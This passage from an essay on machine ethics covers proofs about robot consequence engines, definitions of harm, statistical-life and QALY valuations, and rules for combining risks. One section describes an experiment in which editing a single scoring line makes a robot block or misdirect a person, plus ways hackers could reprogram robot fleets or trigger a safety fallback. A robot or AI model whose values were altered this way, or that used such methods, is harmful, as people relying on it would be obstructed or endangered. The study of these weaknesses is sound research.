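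Learning by reward can also give a machine an ethical theory that nobody chose. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that attaching numbers to outcomes tends to make a machine consequentialist, because only the results of its actions earn rewards. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests giving a machine several policies, one of them bound by explicit rules, and having another program choose or blend them. The paper leaves open whether such a machine can avoid turning all its ethical guidance back into a single reward number. The blending program would need some way to weight each policy.

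Specialists still treat the combination of rules and learning as unfinished. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports the criticism that some hybrids have both the rigidity of rules and the opacity of learning. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) describes an ethical governor, a component that checks proposed actions against rules and blocks those that fail. The paper lists joining learned perception to readable rules in real time as a research gap. In their January 2026 *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first international workshop explicitly devoted to bridging formal methods and ethics that emerges within AI systems.

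The choice of moral theory is also unsettled. In *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*, Scallan (2026) reports on a tutorial held in Manchester that November, where the economist Marcus Pivato discussed how to choose when moral theories disagree. One proposal treats the theories as voters and counts their votes. Pivato ended with the open question of how an agent should revise its views when the possible outcomes, its awareness of them and the moral theories can all change.

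### What a proof covers

An engineer can at least try to prove that a robot follows its rules. Ordinary testing covers only the situations testers try. In model checking, a program explores every state that another program can reach and checks whether some property always holds. Dennis and colleagues applied this to the consequence engine in their five-by-five grid. The grid replaced the e-pucks' arena because the model checker needed a finite number of states.

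The hole was in the central square, and the robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, while each human had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole. The designers gave the engine a severity map, which assigns a whole number to each outcome, and an order of precedence that put humans ahead of the robot. The engine filtered the actions twice:

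$$A_1 = \underset{a \in A}{\arg\min} \sum_{o \in H(a)} f(o), \qquad A_2 = \underset{a \in A_1}{\arg\min} \sum_{o \in R(a)} f(o)$$

*A* is the set of available actions, *H(a)* and *R(a)* are the outcomes of action *a* for the humans and the robot, and *f* is the severity map. The first filter keeps the actions with the lowest total severity for the humans. The second keeps whichever of those are best for the robot. The robot then chooses the remaining action that takes it closest to its goal.

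The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that a human in danger never fell if the robot had a safe path to that human. Dennis and colleagues could not prove that humans never fell, because the hole sometimes blocked the robot's way to human 2.

The team then checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides and the robot collides. That makes 65,536 cases. The engine chose an action that made the human fall only when all four actions would have done so.

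This shows that the engine follows its designers' priorities, but not that the scores are right. Suppose a fall scores 10 and a collision 4, as in the original hole example. The result about falls would still hold if a collision scored 1 or 9. The exact number matters once the engine adds up harms to several people. Three collisions at 4 points each come to 12, so the engine would let one person fall to spare three others a collision. At 3 points each they come to 9, and it would accept the collisions. A model checker can confirm that the program does either sum correctly, but it has no independent measure of how bad a collision is. Dennis and colleagues say that their engine relies on priorities that somebody else has already decided.

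Their proof also applied to a rebuilt engine in a much cruder world, where the chances of rescue were very different from those in the e-puck experiment. Bremner and colleagues therefore wrote a tool that automatically translates their walking robot's decision code for the model checker. With two options, the checker confirmed each of Asimov's three laws in under a minute. With three, the team gave up after a week. They got results only after adding assumptions, for example that if option A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. Even then, checking each law took between 64 and 77 hours. The robot in the experiments compared up to five options, though Bremner and colleagues considered three enough for the proof.

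The checker tried every possible answer to questions such as which option leaves the human closer to danger, and confirmed that the robot would choose correctly given those answers. It did not measure any distances, so the proof does not cover the distance at which danger begins or favour either of the two thresholds the team used. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but write that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". The reasons are right only in the sense that they match the chosen code of ethics. The team chose Asimov's laws because they were familiar and simple, and did not consider them a workable code.

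### One changed line of code

A proof about one version of a program also does not cover later edited versions. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) describe an experiment based on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. A NAO robot stood in for the human player and walked to one of two spots on the floor. One spot earned a reward and the other a penalty. A second NAO, the assistant, had information about which was which. It predicted where the player was heading and evaluated five options: do nothing, walk to either spot, or point to either spot. It scored each option by how desirable the predicted result was.

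At first the score reflected what was good for the player. If the player headed for the wrong spot, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right one. Otherwise it stayed out of the way. Vanderelst and Winfield then left the prediction code alone and changed the single line that calculated the score, so that the assistant pursued its own reward. It walked to the right spot and blocked the player from reaching it. Finally they changed only that line again, to reverse the sign of the player's result. The assistant now pointed players who had chosen correctly to the wrong spot and let the others continue to the wrong spot and be penalized.

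Vanderelst and Winfield discuss three ways this could happen outside the laboratory. A manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits its customers, a user or technician could choose harmful settings, or hackers could change the settings of a whole fleet of cars. Standards and the fear of exposure might restrain manufacturers, and fixed settings would deal with careless users. Against hackers, they suggest encrypting the rules or having the robot verify them with a secure server, and switching off its explicit ethics if the check fails. They doubt this would stop an attacker determined enough to steal the keys. The fallback might even help an attacker who only wanted to stop the robot from rescuing people, since blocking the connection to the server could be enough to trigger it.

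Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that robots with explicit ethics are "uniquely vulnerable", because a few rules control so much of what they do. Their experiment shows how easily someone with access to the code can turn a helpful robot into an opponent. But they did not try the same attack on a robot without explicit ethics, so they have argued for the comparison without testing it. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will go in order to avoid hitting them. Removing its harm scores would take away a convenient line to edit, but a hacker would still have the predictions and the steering.

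### Whether to build them at all

In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen asked whether people have a moral duty to try to build ethical robots. According to Winfield, they gave a qualified yes. They argued that people could trust a machine operating far from its designers and owners only if it took account of the harm its actions might do, a requirement that goes beyond traditional product safety.

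Winfield used to think the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he explained that the shell-game experiment had changed his mind. He now had very serious doubts about letting safety-critical robots such as driverless cars make ethical decisions, even with strong regulation. The title of his 2025 talk, which ends "and why we probably shouldn't", reflects the same view. In the talk, he said that no real-world ethical robots existed and none seemed likely for some years, so the ethics of the people who build robots was much more urgent.

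Winfield's claim that none exist depends on what counts as one. The Waymo car that swerved around a fallen person in Austin avoided causing harm itself, whereas the e-puck left its route to protect someone from a hole, a danger it hadn't created. Neither the Austin case nor the Santa Monica case shows a car doing that. By this stricter test, Winfield still seems to be right about cars.

General-purpose AI models are a harder case. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 often behaved like one of Moor's explicit ethical agents, explaining what made a task dangerous and choosing whether to refuse, ask or take a precaution. It is also a commercial product, whereas Winfield's examples were laboratory prototypes. Winfield's statement remains literally true because the model isn't a robot, but a company could connect such a model to one. The 2026 results suggest that the robot would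 recognise many dangers but still too often fail to handle them.

Another difficulty with Winfield's advice against building explicit ethics into cars is that a car without written harm scores still has priorities. Those priorities would be harder for a hacker to reverse with one edit, but also harder for an inspector to find.

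## What counts as harm and how it becomes a number

Somebody has to supply the harm scores before a driverless car or a consequence engine can rank its options. In the hole example, the human's score reflected only how she ended up. But saying that a robot harmed someone usually means that it left her worse off, which requires a baseline for comparison.

### Worse than what?

Most philosophers start from the counterfactual comparative account of harm, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. A car that knocks down a pedestrian harms him because he would otherwise have walked on. A surgeon who sets a broken leg hurts the patient but doesn't harm her overall, since the leg would have healed worse without treatment.

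The counterfactual account has difficulty with cases where a second cause would have done the same damage. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) retell an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so on this account the heart attack did him no harm. They add a military case, in which a drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group was going to kill everyone in it. The drone plainly harmed the refugees, even though they would have died anyway.

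It is also hard to distinguish harming from failing to help under this account. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, the account implies that he has harmed Robin, who would have been better off with the clubs. By the same reasoning, everyone constantly harms anyone they could have given something to. Robot designers who follow Asimov's First Law can't ignore this problem, because the law also covers inaction, so somebody has to decide which inactions count.

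Bradley concluded that harm was "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace the concept with more coherent ones. In 2022 two teams tried to repair the concept instead, both using causal models, which are sets of equations for how events depend on one another. A program can use such a model to work out what would have happened if one event had been different.

### Measuring harm against a default action

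Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a chosen default action. Their formula, written here for a countable list of outcomes, is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here *a* is the action taken, *x* the circumstances and *y* the actual outcome. The default action is *ā*, *y\** is an outcome it might have produced, and *U* is how good an outcome is for the person. For each outcome the default could have produced, the formula measures how much better off the person would have been, then averages the results, weighted by probability. Outcomes that would have left the person worse off count as zero, so they can't cancel the losses.

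Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the other 40 percent, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With either treatment, 80 patients in 100 survive, so a program that counts only survival would score the two treatments equally, but doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20 percent of patients, and half of those would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. The expected benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both, which is how much each raises survival above the untreated rate of 0.5. Richens and colleagues proved that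 ordinary expected utility always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, plus a constant. It therefore lets a benefit to one patient cancel an equal harm to another.

To break the tie, they subtract harm a second time with a weight λ, which they call harm aversion:

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

With any λ above zero, the program chooses treatment 1. The penalty differs from ordinary caution. In one example, an assistant managing Alice's $80 investment can enlarge or shrink it, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. A program that penalizes uncertain returns never chooses the trade and may cancel the investment, because it treats market swings as effects of its own actions. A harm-averse program never lowers Alice's expected return. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 percent and the drug's effect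 by only 2 percent.

Richens and colleagues also proved, under mild assumptions, that no program whose objective is based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes can reliably avoid needless harm. For any such objective, the effects of actions could change so that the program would choose a more harmful action with no greater expected benefit. The danger scores in the hole example are such an objective. The theorem relies on the team's own definition of harm, which depends on a default action, so anyone who disputes the choice of default can also dispute which harms count as needless.

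Whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs depends on the default action. Batman owes Robin nothing, so the default is to keep the clubs, and keeping them does no harm. If Batman were a shop assistant and Robin had paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over.

The calculation needs an extra step when a second cause would have produced the same harm. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. The program calculates the direct harm by working out what Bob would have had if Alice had not robbed him and Eve had still stayed away, as she in fact did. This gives the expected answer, but the step isn't always appropriate. If Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture, most people would judge from her overall effect that she did him no harm. Because this case can have the same causal structure as a robbery that prevents a bigger one, Richens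 and colleagues leave the choice between direct and total harm to whoever asks the question.

### Measuring harm against a default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues instead use a default utility, a level of welfare that a person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and if choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they allow some facts to stay as they actually were. In Batman's case, they hold fixed that the cannonball killed nobody. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

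Their default can vary with local custom. A waiter in the United States who receives no tip falls below what he can expect, but a waiter in a country without tipping does not. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turned the definition into an amount:

$$\text{harm} = \max\{0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\}$$

In this formula, *u(o)* is the utility of the actual outcome, *u(o′)* is the utility of the outcome it is causally compared with, and *d* is the default utility. If several comparisons qualify, the largest result counts. Because of the minimum, falling short of an unreachable default doesn't count as harm. Suppose the default is the customary $20 tip, with a utility of 0.2, but Alice has only $5 and the restaurant takes only cash tips. Giving $5 does the waiter no harm, while giving $1 harms him by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

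Changing the default can reverse a decision. In another of their examples, a drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures her completely or kills her. Suppose the chance of death is 10 percent. If she expects full health, the drug's harm is 0.5 and the surgery's expected harm is 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. If she has lived with the drug for years and regards 0.5 as normal, the drug's harm is zero and the surgery's expected harm is 0.05, so the drug is less harmful.

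The teams disagree about the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues compare every option with every other. They put the harm of treatment 1 at 0.16, not 0, because treatment 2 would have cured 80 percent of the 20 percent of patients whom treatment 1 fails to save. For treatment 2 they count all of the 20 percent whom it kills, which gives 0.2. They object that if the default is to give no treatment, a hospital that turns everyone away harms nobody and so scores better on harm than one that uses treatment 2. Richens and colleagues can answer that the default for a doctor with a duty to treat is the standard treatment. Their paper uses that default for a doctor who neglects a patient, and uses no treatment as the default for a passing bystander.

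They offer their own counterexample to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank could swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sniper fires. The soldier was certain to die, but the rival definition allows the modeller to hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot, which makes the officer count as having harmed the soldier. This seems a serious flaw in a definition meant for assigning responsibility.

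Beckers and colleagues don't expect any definition to settle every dispute, because reasonable people can choose different defaults. The theory of causation behind their definition is also still changing. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes a new theory, again to handle cases with a backup cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a paper on AI agents, uses both a causal and a counterfactual version of harm.

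### One crash, two baselines

A driving example by Beckers and colleagues shows how much depends on the baseline. A self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car 8 seconds ahead. Its passenger, Bob, is supposed to have 10 seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert him. It steers into the safety fence and injures him. Being unhurt is worth 1 to Bob, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the stationary car 0.

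The manufacturer compares the fence with doing nothing, and Bob compares it with an alert, after which he thinks he could have steered round the obstacle. The default-action formula gives each of them a different harm score for the same crash:

| Default action | Bob's utility under the default | Harm from hitting the fence |
|---|---|---|
| The car does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The car alerts Bob, who avoids the obstacle | 1 | 0.5 |

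Bob may overrate his driving. If he would have escaped only 40 percent of the time and hit the stationary car otherwise, the expected harm from the fence falls to 0.2. The fence would then have had the higher expected utility, 0.5 against 0.4 for the alert, but it would still have harmed Bob in the cases where he would have escaped.

With a default utility of 1, the other definition gives a harm of 0.5 even if doing nothing was the only alternative, because it allows the fact that the car did not hit the obstacle to be held fixed. For this situation, Beckers and colleagues add a category of strict harm, which excludes cases in which the alternative would have turned out worse. The manufacturer can therefore admit to harming Bob and still argue that the harm was justified.

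The choice of baseline can also change who gets hit. In the case of the child and the cyclist, braking carried a risk of 0.09 and steering 0.08, so a car that compared the totals steered. If braking in lane is the default action, braking harms nobody, while steering causes an expected harm of 0.08 to the cyclist and an expected benefit of 0.09 to the child. With a harm aversion above 0.125, the extra penalty for harming the cyclist outweighs the 0.01 difference in risk, and the car brakes. If steering is the default, braking causes an expected harm of 0.09 to the child, and the car steers however harm-averse it is. A deontologist who objects that the cyclist was in no danger until the car turned is in effect choosing braking as the default.

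### From injuries to dollars

A baseline determines which outcomes to compare, but the program also needs a measure of how much worse one is than another. For injuries, researchers usually start from the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades each injury by its threat to life. Level 1 is minor, such as a shallow cut, and level 6 is practically unsurvivable. The levels only rank injuries, so a level 4 injury isn't necessarily twice as bad as a level 2.

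To get from ranks to amounts, governments often use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* explains that economists infer these amounts from surveys and from everyday choices, such as whether people take safer jobs or buy safer cars and bicycle helmets.

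For analyses with a base year of 2025, the US figure for transport is $14.2 million, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). It was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes. The method comes from a memorandum by Trottenberg and Rivkin, *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, which also values each level of injury as a fraction of a death. At the current figure, the fractions give these amounts:

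| AIS level | Fraction of a death | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 |
| 6, unsurvivable | 1 | $14,200,000 |

Skipping this step and simply dividing the AIS level by six can change the car's decision, even when the predictions about the crash stay the same. Suppose the child would suffer a moderate injury and the cyclist a critical one, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 as before. Dividing by six gives a risk of 0.30 for braking and 0.083 for steering, so the car steers. With the official fractions, the risks are 0.042 and 0.059, so it brakes.

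The fractions can also hide large differences in how long injuries disable people, because each fraction is an average for a whole level and the scale groups injuries by the danger of dying.

### A price for small risks

Resources for the Future says that the value of a statistical life is "emphatically not the value of a human life". Each of the 100,000 people gave up $100 to avoid a risk too small to notice. None of them agreed to die for $10 million, and most would presumably refuse any sum to do so. Most also couldn't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. The amount people will pay doesn't rise in proportion to the risk, so multiplying what they pay to avoid a tiny risk doesn't show what they would pay to avoid certain death.

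Other people also feel differently once the victim is a known person. Nobody expects a government's rescuers to abandon a trapped miner when the cost passes $14.2 million, but the same government may reject a road barrier that costs more than that per death prevented.

The figure suits a fleet's general policies best. In an example by Beckers and colleagues, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per trip, and driving at 80 percent of the limit halves that chance. At $14.2 million per death, the added safety of the slower trip is worth $7.10, which a company could compare with what passengers would pay to arrive sooner. The cyclist's 10 percent chance of a critical injury is far above the risks economists use to derive the figure. A car choosing between her and the child can still use the fractions, since only their ratios matter, but those ratios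 then have to be justified by how bad the injuries are, not by what people paid for safety.

Even for small risks, people's choices may not be a sound guide. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, found that people either neglect very unlikely events or give them too much weight. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and deaths rose as a result. In the speed example, most people would still prefer the faster car after hearing the numbers. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce that preference by counting a one-in-two-million chance of death as zero. But over a billion trips, the faster policy would kill about 1,000 people instead of 500.

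### When a regulator stops pricing deaths

For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency used a dollar figure called the value of a statistical life to price the deaths its air pollution rules would prevent. When it tightened the limit on fine particles in 2024, it said the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, notes that the agency's analyses still used the value of a statistical life early in the second Trump administration.

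The agency changed course on January 12, 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). That day it published its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, which generate power for data centers and other users. The analysis (EPA, 2026) gives the costs to industry in dollars and the pollution in tons, with a net cut in nitrogen oxides of 15 to 296 tons in 2032. Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* reports that the agency listed some health effects of fine particles and ozone but did not estimate the benefits of reducing them. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) describes an internal email that extended this practice to all proposals from the agency's air office.

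The EPA argued that its old figures gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that the air is cleaner and the remaining effects are harder to estimate. In Axios's *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), a spokesperson said that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" people's health. The agency said it would resume putting dollar values on the benefits once it had better models.

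Resources for the Future replies that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its central estimates for decades, and that most expert reviews found no level below which fine particles stop killing people. It also points out that the costs are uncertain. The turbine analysis has six lines on cost uncertainty and still reports the costs in dollars. This last point is hard to answer, because if uncertainty were a reason to leave out the benefits, it would also be a reason to leave out the costs. Uncertainty about a number is a reason to publish a wide range.

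Officials can still consider deaths that have no dollar value, but anyone who subtracts the published costs from the published benefits in effect counts those deaths as zero. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing federal standards for power plants and light vehicles would lose about $780 billion in air-quality benefits, on top of the lost climate benefits. The Department of Transportation still values each death prevented on the road at $14.2 million, so the same government puts a dollar value on preventing those deaths but not on preventing deaths through cleaner air.

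### Years of life instead of lives

Health services more often count years of life than deaths. Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, are years of life multiplied by a health score from 0 for death to 1 for full health. A drug adds two QALYs if it gives a patient four more years at a score of 0.5, or if it raises her score from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years. The American injury fractions are also based on QALYs. Trottenberg and Rivkin describe rating each type of injury in QALYs against perfect health and then grouping the ratings by AIS level.

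In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which medicines to recommend to the National Health Service. It now normally accepts a cost of £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained, compared with £20,000 to £30,000 before. A drug that costs £64,000 more than the current treatment and adds two QALYs would cost £32,000 per QALY, which is above the old range but within the new one. NICE expects the change to let it recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70.

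The government agreed to the new range as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States, according to a health minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026). NICE argues that the decision belongs with the government because taxes pay for the health service. NICE also allows £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, because companies find such medicines hard to develop and test. So the price allowed for a year of health can be up to ten times higher for reasons unrelated to how much the patient values it.

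These prices can't simply replace the American one. Spread over 40 lost years of full health, the American $14.2 million comes to $355,000 a year, several times the usual English limit. The American figure estimates what people would pay for their own safety, while the English limit governs a shared budget, where money spent on one patient's drug can't be spent on another's care. A designer who took the value of a death from the American system and the value of a disability from the English one would give disability far too low a value relative to death.

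### Objections to putting harm on one scale

Willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. If a rich person would pay $300 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and a poor person would pay $30, their statistical lives are worth $30 million and $3 million. A car that used such personal values would steer towards the poor. The usual response is to average these values. Trottenberg and Rivkin prescribe a single nationwide value for every prevented death, whatever the victim's age or income.

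Using a national average solves the problem within a country, but poor people may then have to buy more safety than they want where they have to pay for a safety measure themselves. The problem remains between countries, because a carmaker that used each country's own average would protect pedestrians less in poorer countries, even if it sold the same car there.

Critics of QALYs have a different objection, that the measure gives less weight to saving disabled people. Suppose two people would each live ten more years if a treatment saved them, one in full health and the other with a disability that gives her a score of 0.6. Saving the first adds ten QALYs and saving the second adds only six, although she may value her life just as much. A car that scored deaths this way would count killing a wheelchair user as less harm than killing someone in full health with the same life expectancy.

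Defenders reply that QALYs mostly compare treatments, not people, and that a disabled patient can gain more from a treatment because her score has more room to rise. NICE also makes allowances for severe illness and health inequalities, and its committees consider more than cost. These replies answer the objection for many decisions about medicines, but not for the two people in the example, since no treatment will remove the disability. Some analysts therefore give every added year of life the same score for everyone. That removes the penalty but also discards some useful information, since two drugs that each add ten years now tie even if one leaves patients in constant pain. For a car that can only guess at strangers' health, an equal score for every death seems clearly better.

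Some harms may not be comparable, a problem that philosophers call incommensurability. Many people can't say whether losing their sight would be worse than losing the use of their legs. If the two were equal, adding a bruise to the blindness would make it the worse of the two. Yet people who couldn't decide before usually still can't. Neither harm seems worse, but they don't seem equal either. If each harm is given a single number, the two numbers must either be equal or differ, so they must misdescribe the case.

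The car has to do something, and whatever it does will favour one harm over the other, but that doesn't justify giving each harm a single number. A designer could instead give each harm a range and treat overlapping ranges as undecided, leaving the choice to some other consideration or to chance. The program would still choose a broken finger over a broken neck, because those ranges don't overlap.

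A program could also rank death above any amount of lesser harm, using a fixed order of criteria like the one Bremner and colleagues gave their walking robot. This would fit an observation by the philosopher Alastair Norcross, whose puzzle Beckers and colleagues discuss, that most people think one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. But if five million people with headaches each drive out to buy tablets, at a one-in-a-million risk of dying on the way, five of them will die on average. A program that always ranked death first would forbid the trip, though hardly anyone thinks they should stay at home.

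Beckers and colleagues suggest that people ignore the risk of driving because it is familiar, but would overrate the same risk from a poisonous gas. That may explain why the judgements conflict, but it doesn't help a designer choose between them, since about five people die in either case.

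## How harms to different people are combined

Suppose a car has two ways past three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo. Action A puts Ana at a risk of 0.20 and leaves the other two safe. Action B puts all three at a risk of 0.08. Assume that any collision would be fatal, so each person's risk is their chance of dying. Even with these numbers, the car can't choose between the actions without an aggregation rule.

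### Five rules for three people

The simplest rule picks the action with the lowest total:

$$\underset{a}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(a)$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>(a)* is the risk to person *i* if the car takes action *a*. The total is 0.20 for A and 0.24 for B, so the car takes A. Each total is also the expected number of deaths. In 100 such scenes, about 20 people would die if the car took A and about 24 if it took B.

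Maximin picks the action whose worst-off person fares best, which here means keeping the highest individual risk as low as possible:

$$\underset{a}{\arg\min}\; \max_i\, r_i(a)$$

The highest risk is 0.20 under A and 0.08 under B, so the car takes B.

An equality rule looks only at the differences between people, averaged over every pair:

$$D(a) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |r_i(a) - r_j(a)|$$

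The three differences under A are 0.20, 0.20 and 0, which average 0.133. They are all zero under B, so the car again chooses B. Equality is a poor guide by itself, because an action that gave all three people a risk of 0.9 would score as well as B.

A strict priority order ranks the people and uses each lower rank only to break ties:

$$A_1 = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\; r_1(a), \qquad A_2 = \underset{a \in A_1}{\arg\min}\; r_2(a), \;\ldots$$

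The car takes B if Ana ranks first, and A if Ben or Cleo does. The engine that Dennis and colleagues verified ranks humans and robots in this way, but it adds up the harms to the humans.

A lottery leaves the choice to chance. A coin toss gives each action a probability of one half. A weighted lottery gives each action a probability in proportion to *n<sub>a</sub>*, the number of people who do best under it:

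$$P(a) = \frac{n_a}{\sum_b n_b}$$

Ben and Cleo do best under A and Ana does best under B, so A has a probability of two thirds.

### One number decides who bears the danger

A programmer who cares about both the total and equality can put them in one score:

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(a) + k\,D(a)$$

Action A scores 0.067 + 0.133*k* and action B scores 0.08, so the two are equal at *k* = 0.1. If *k* is 0.09, the car takes A and Ana bears all the danger. If *k* is 0.11, it takes B, which cuts her risk by more than half but puts Ben and Cleo in danger and adds 0.04 expected deaths. The driving planner by Geisslinger and colleagues mixes similar aims. IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles* describes it as minimising risk, giving priority to those worst affected and trying to treat everyone equally.

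The parameter *k* sets how much of a rise in the average risk the programmer will accept to narrow the average gap. When *k* is 0.1, the programmer accepts a rise of one percentage point in the average risk to close an average gap of ten points. The programmer has to choose *k*, because facts about cars and collisions don't determine it.

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people agreeing on principles without knowing who they would turn out to be, and argued that they would use maximin to protect themselves against the worst position. Derek Leben adapted this idea for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). His algorithm estimates each person's probability of survival under each action and applies maximin to those probabilities.

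The economist John Harsanyi thought Rawls had chosen the wrong rule. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, he imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one at home and a far better one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she would have to fly, and the plane might crash. Maximin ranks choices only by their worst possible outcomes, so under that rule she should stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash.

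Leben's version at least distinguishes a remote chance of death from a high one, but it has a similar fault when many people are involved. Suppose the car can cut one person's risk from 0.50 to 0.49 by raising the risk to each of 100 bystanders from 0 to 0.48. Under maximin, this is the better choice, even though it adds about 48 expected deaths.

Harsanyi thought that people who didn't know their position would want the best average. If Ana, Ben and Cleo are equally likely to be the exposed person, A gives each of them a risk of 0.067 beforehand and B gives each 0.08, so all three should prefer A. That seems right if the exposed position falls to people at random. If it always falls to the cyclist, then cyclists face a risk of 0.20 under A every time, and the case for a higher *k* is much stronger.

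### Whether numbers count at all

Every rule that uses a total assumes that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied this. He took Foot's case of a scarce drug that can save either one patient or five others, and called the one patient David. If the drug belonged to David, Taurek thought, he would do nothing wrong by taking it. If someone told David that five deaths would be worse than his own, they would have to answer "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose a life, as David would, but nobody would lose five. Similarly, many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

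Taurek would save five objects from a fire rather than one, if all six were equally valuable, because the five together were worth more to him. He thought people mattered differently, because of what each stood to lose. Someone with no ties to any of the six patients should therefore toss a coin between saving the one and saving the five, and he would do the same if the larger group were fifty.

A programmer who agreed with Taurek would make the machine choose at random, with equal odds, which group to save. If one group had five people and the other had one, this would kill three people on average, whereas always saving the five would kill one.

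Taurek argues partly from what David may do to what a stranger may do. In a related example, he argues that because a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, a third person may also choose to save the man's arm. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, identifies the premise that the third person's duty must match the arm owner's, and asks what difference between them could make it false. One difference is that the arm belongs to the man and not to the third person. Most of us think people may give extra importance to their own lives and limbs. A driverless car has no life or limbs of its own, so this permission doesn't extend to it unless there is a reason for it to favour one person.

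Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, gives another argument against refusing to add. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. For each of three patients, one pill restores both arms and more pills do nothing. The fourth patient regains one limb per pill. If the doctor compares people only in pairs and always favours the larger individual benefit, she will prefer to give each pill to one of the three rather than to the fourth, because two limbs are better than one. But if she compares giving one pill to each of the three with giving all three pills to the fourth, she will prefer the latter, because the fourth would regain three limbs and each of the others only two. Considering each pill separately then leads her back to giving one to each of the three, so her preferences form a cycle.

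A program built on such comparisons would never settle on an option. Bremner and colleagues' walking robot also compares options in pairs, but it avoids the cycle because it ranks them by one human's distance from danger. Taurek could avoid it too, since he did not say that the larger individual loss must always take priority. But then his argument gives a programmer little guidance when losses differ, as Ana's and Ben's do.

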